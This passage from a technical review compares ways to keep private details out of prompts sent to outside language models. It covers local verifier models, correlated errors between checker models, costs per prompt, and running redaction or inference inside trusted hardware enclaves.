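Ornith has more parameters in total, but it uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, while Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion. The extra computation made Qwen less than half as fast as Ornith. Qwen scored 2.5 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that ability levels off among models that people can run locally. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models, especially as both descend from the Qwen family.

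Part of the gap also comes from the attack-style questions, which led the local model to report fewer values. On 399 unredacted prompts, Ornith recovered 45.7% of the values with those questions and 76.2% when asked simply to list what it found. The higher figure is close to the 77% to 79% that outside models recovered from a different set of prompts with attack-style questions. The outside models might also have recovered more with the plainer question, so this comparison may understate their ability. But for values stated in the text, changing the question helped far more than changing the local model.

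Small models have more trouble with private facts that a reader has to infer. Before using Gemini 2.5 Pro for their codebook method, Grötzner and Tippe tried three Gemma 3 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on a consumer graphics card. When the models had to recognise health, beliefs and similar data from context, agreement was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was about zero). The researchers conclude that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters cannot yet do this task.

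The trial shows that a company should not expect such a model to work without further training. It is weaker evidence about model size in general, because all three models came from one family and were heavily compressed. Data of this kind was also rare in the final test set, appearing in only 10 of the 127 prompts, and with so few cases a model that never flags anything gets an alpha near zero too.

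Ornith-1.5 and Qwen3.8 are newer and larger than the Gemma models, and Ornith's listing results show that a current local model can find most of what a text states. Hu and colleagues tested neither model on the codebook's harder question, so their results do not show whether newer local models can infer a diagnosis from context. A company could find out by running the codebook on a few hundred of its own labelled prompts, including enough sensitive ones to measure the miss rate. Grötzner and Tippe also suggest training a small model on a large model's written reasoning, but they have not tried it.

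### Re-testing with an outside model

Hu and colleagues try to make up for the weak local verifier by having stronger outside models attack the final redacted prompt. These models never receive the original prompt, but they do receive any sensitive information the redaction missed, so the test exposes the prompts that most need it.

The researchers accept this and treat the re-test as a controlled first disclosure to the kind of provider that would have received the prompt anyway. If the destination's provider runs the test, a failed test can prevent further processing, but the provider has already seen the prompt. If another company runs it, the user has to trust that company as well. The researchers argue that the test still helps a user choose a provider and stops a leaking prompt before the provider stores it or trains on it. The second benefit is doubtful, because a provider that logs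 prompts will log the re-test too.

The questions can also reveal information about the original prompt. From "Which hospital treated this person?", the provider can infer that the original named a hospital. A request to list every personal detail in the text reveals less, and the user's machine can compare the answer with the private list. This would also catch private values missing from the list. Hu and colleagues give such values as a main reason for re-testing, but in their own re-test they asked only about values on the list.

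The outside model is safer to use on invented practice prompts. It can read both versions of each, and a leak would harm nobody. The company can then see what its local verifier misses and improve the questions before checking real prompts. The practice set should include redacted prompts, because the local model's disadvantage was more than twice as large on those as on unredacted text.

### Shared blind spots

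Grötzner and Tippe warn of "model circularity", in which a model that missed a secret while redacting misses it again while checking. If the redactor leaves in an unusual job title, a verifier trained on similar data may miss it too. Hu and colleagues used Ornith as both redactor and verifier, and the e-mail study used one model family for its checker and both of its evaluators.

A verifier from a different family helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs agreed 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard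 and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they were from different companies.

The same study used some models to judge the others' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The overstatement was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company. A verifier that decides for itself what is private could approve a redactor's mistakes in the same way, which is another reason to give it a list of what is private from a different model.

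Judges may also prefer text that they wrote themselves. *LLM-Redactor* tested for this by having two models compare answers to original and redacted prompts. A Qwen model preferred the answer to the original 78% of the time, and a Llama model 75% of the time. Qwen had written both answers in every pair, so a preference for its own writing could not have favoured either one, though *LLM-Redactor* takes the results as a sign of minimal family bias. The Llama figure also comes from only 20 prompts.

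Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. Applied to leaks, it is

*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *J* is the share of leaking prompts that both verifiers miss, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because both verifiers tend to miss the same kinds of leaks.

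The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of extracting the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from small classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, so they may not match exactly what written verdicts would show.

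In the earlier example, the verifier missed 20 of 100 leaking prompts. The table shows the formula's predictions when a second verifier checks the same prompts and the system stops any prompt that either verifier flags.

| Second verifier | Leaking prompts sent |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Misses 20%, with independent errors | 4 |
| Misses 20%, from another family (*ρ* = 0.26) | 8 |
| Misses 20%, from the same family (*ρ* = 0.36) | 10 |
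| Misses 10%, from the same family (*ρ* = 0.36) | 6 |

A second verifier is still worth having, but it lets through about twice as many leaks as it would if its errors were independent. Halving its miss rate prevents more leaks than switching to a model from another family. A company choosing between a strong model from the redactor's family and a weak one from another should therefore test both on its own prompts rather than choose by family alone.

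Running one model several times provides even less independent evidence. The 94.75% unanimity across five runs in the codebook study shows that Gemini is consistent, but doesn't measure its accuracy. Agreement was also highest where the task was easiest. All five runs agreed on every prompt about direct identifiers, but on only 83.5% of those about trade secrets revealed by context. A split vote still signals doubt, so the system could send those prompts to a person.

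Large panels have a similar weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

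At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A leak check can avoid this by acting on a single flag. That produces more false blocks, so a flag from only one of several verifiers is a better reason to repair the prompt or send it for human review than to block it.

Some shared errors can also be found with little effort and without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. For leaks, the pair could be "This text reveals where the person was treated" and "This text does not reveal where the person was treated". In the models' written answers, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It cannot expose the rest, because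 a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

### Time and money

The published costs differ by a factor of several thousand:

| Method | Average time per prompt | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.03 seconds | Redaction with pattern rules and a name detector |
| Detectors and a local model with 3 billion parameters (*LLM-Redactor*) | 1.7 to 2.5 seconds | Redaction and rewording |
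| Codebook (Grötzner and Tippe) | 14.24 seconds | One redaction by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Probing loop (Hu and colleagues) | 203 seconds | Redaction, both checks and repairs |

Only the last row includes a separate verifier, so the other rows show roughly what a single check of each kind might take. The times for *LLM-Redactor* are medians for four kinds of prompt.

The codebook figure also comes from Google's servers, because Gemini was used in place of a local model that did not yet exist. Each prompt cost 1.9 US cents at November 2025 prices, or half that for work that could wait. The time depended mostly on how much the model reasoned. Ordinary prompts took 11.9 seconds on average, difficult ones 22.8, and the slowest 48.

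The probing loop ran on a desktop Mac and made about ten calls to the model for each prompt. The median time per prompt was 166 seconds, and the slowest prompt took almost 20 minutes. The 75 or more probes in each round took up most of that time. Running them in parallel would save time, and using fewer would save more, but then the leak test might never be able to pass a prompt.

For a company that redacts 1,000 prompts a day, Presidio would need half a minute of computing in total. The codebook would need about four hours and cost $19. The probing loop would need 56 hours, so the company would have to keep three such machines running almost continuously.

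If someone is waiting for the answer, their time costs more than the computing. The table assumes that an hour of an employee's time costs $60 and that both of the slower methods catch 80% of leaking prompts. It leaves out hardware, electricity and false blocks.

| | Codebook | Probing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per prompt | 26 cents | $3.38 |
| Cost per leak caught if 1 prompt in 10 leaks | $3.20 | $42 |
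| Cost per leak caught if 1 prompt in 1,000 leaks | $320 | $4,230 |

Even $42 is little to pay to keep a patient's record or an unannounced merger private, but $4,230 is far too much if most of the leaks would be first names in routine e-mails. Pattern matching is cheap enough to use on every prompt. A check like the codebook suits prompts from a legal, medical or personnel department, where leaks are more likely and more harmful. The full loop makes sense only for very sensitive prompts that can wait, such as a batch of case files processed overnight.

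Grötzner and Tippe propose a router, a quick classifier that lets harmless prompts skip the slow model. Nearly all of their 75 everyday prompts would have skipped it, which would have prevented many of the needless edits that spoiled answers. But a quick classifier may recognise only obvious secrets and miss the contextual ones that the slow model is there to find. Routing by department as well would reduce that risk, because every prompt from the legal team would get the full check regardless of its wording.

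The choice of local model also affects the price. *PrivScope* (2026) tested models with up to 4 billion parameters that prepare requests for an outside service and remove private details. Phi-3 wrote longer requests than the others, which left more text to check and raised the price of the outside call. Finding the private details took less than 2% of the processing time, and most of the rest was spent deciding which details the outside service needed. If a verifier's processing time is divided the same way, a faster detector will save very little of it.

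### Answering locally or in an enclave

A company can avoid much of this work by answering more prompts locally. In the *LLM-Redactor* tests, redaction and rewording left 13.9% of ordinary personal details wholly or partly readable in the prompts sent. When a local model first answered the prompts it classed as simple, the figure fell to 0.6%. For company code, the figure started at 55.8% and fell only to 31.3%, because fewer of those prompts were simple enough to answer locally.

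A local model that can judge whether a redacted prompt still supports a good answer may also be good enough to write the answer. Grötzner and Tippe reply that checking a text for identifying details takes less knowledge than answering every question a user might ask. That is convincing for values stated in the text, but less so for the rest of the verifier's job. The verifier needs some of the destination model's knowledge to recognize that an error code is useless without the product's name, or that a stent matters to an exercise plan. The case for sending a prompt out is strongest when the local model can identify which facts matter but cannot work out what follows from them.

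The verifier can also run in a trusted hardware enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the company operating the machine should not be able to read it. Before sending anything, the user's machine checks a signed report of which software the enclave is running, a step called attestation.

The redactor and the verifier can run in an enclave on a rented server, which extends the trust boundary to that server. In *Portcullis*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a redactor inside an enclave based on Intel's TDX technology. Masking a prompt took 34 milliseconds inside the enclave and 32 outside it. Masking the prompt and restoring the names afterwards added 1.33% to the time the destination model needed. But the system used pattern rules and small detectors, so these figures are of little use for estimating the overhead of running a large language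 model as a verifier.

Such a server could also resolve the re-test dilemma, because a strong model could attack the redacted prompt without disclosing it. Hu and colleagues object that this would bring back the weakness of local models. Their objection holds if the enclave can fit only a small model, but an enclave with enough memory could run a large open-weight model.

The destination model can also run in an enclave, so the user could send the original prompt without redaction damaging its meaning. The stent patient could get a target heart rate based on their exact age. *LLM-Redactor* recommends this for prompts that identify someone through context, and estimates that attestation adds less than a tenth of a second, though it did not test a complete system. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes Talaria, which keeps the prompt in a protected machine under the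 user's control and leaves the heaviest calculations to the provider's ordinary processors. The provider would have to support such an arrangement, so users cannot add it to an existing service themselves.

With an enclave, users trust the hardware and the software running on it instead of the provider's promises. Zhan and colleagues mention TDXdown, a 2024 attack on the Intel technology they used, which later updates fixed. Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program does not log prompts or contain a flaw that exposes them.

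*LLM-Redactor* suggests choosing among these options by how much leakage the user can accept. If the user can accept none, it recommends answering locally where possible and otherwise using an enclave or refusing the request. If the user can accept up to 5% of private details leaking word for word, it recommends combining local answering with redaction and rewording. In the paper's own tests, that combination met the limit for personal details and passwords but not for company code, where 12.3% leaked.

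Patient records and lawyers' correspondence often belong in the first group. Grötzner and Tippe concede that a method that is right only most of the time may not satisfy the law on professional secrecy. A hospital in that position would do better to spend its money on a stronger local model than on a verifier that approves prompts for an ordinary outside service, however accurate the verifier is on average.
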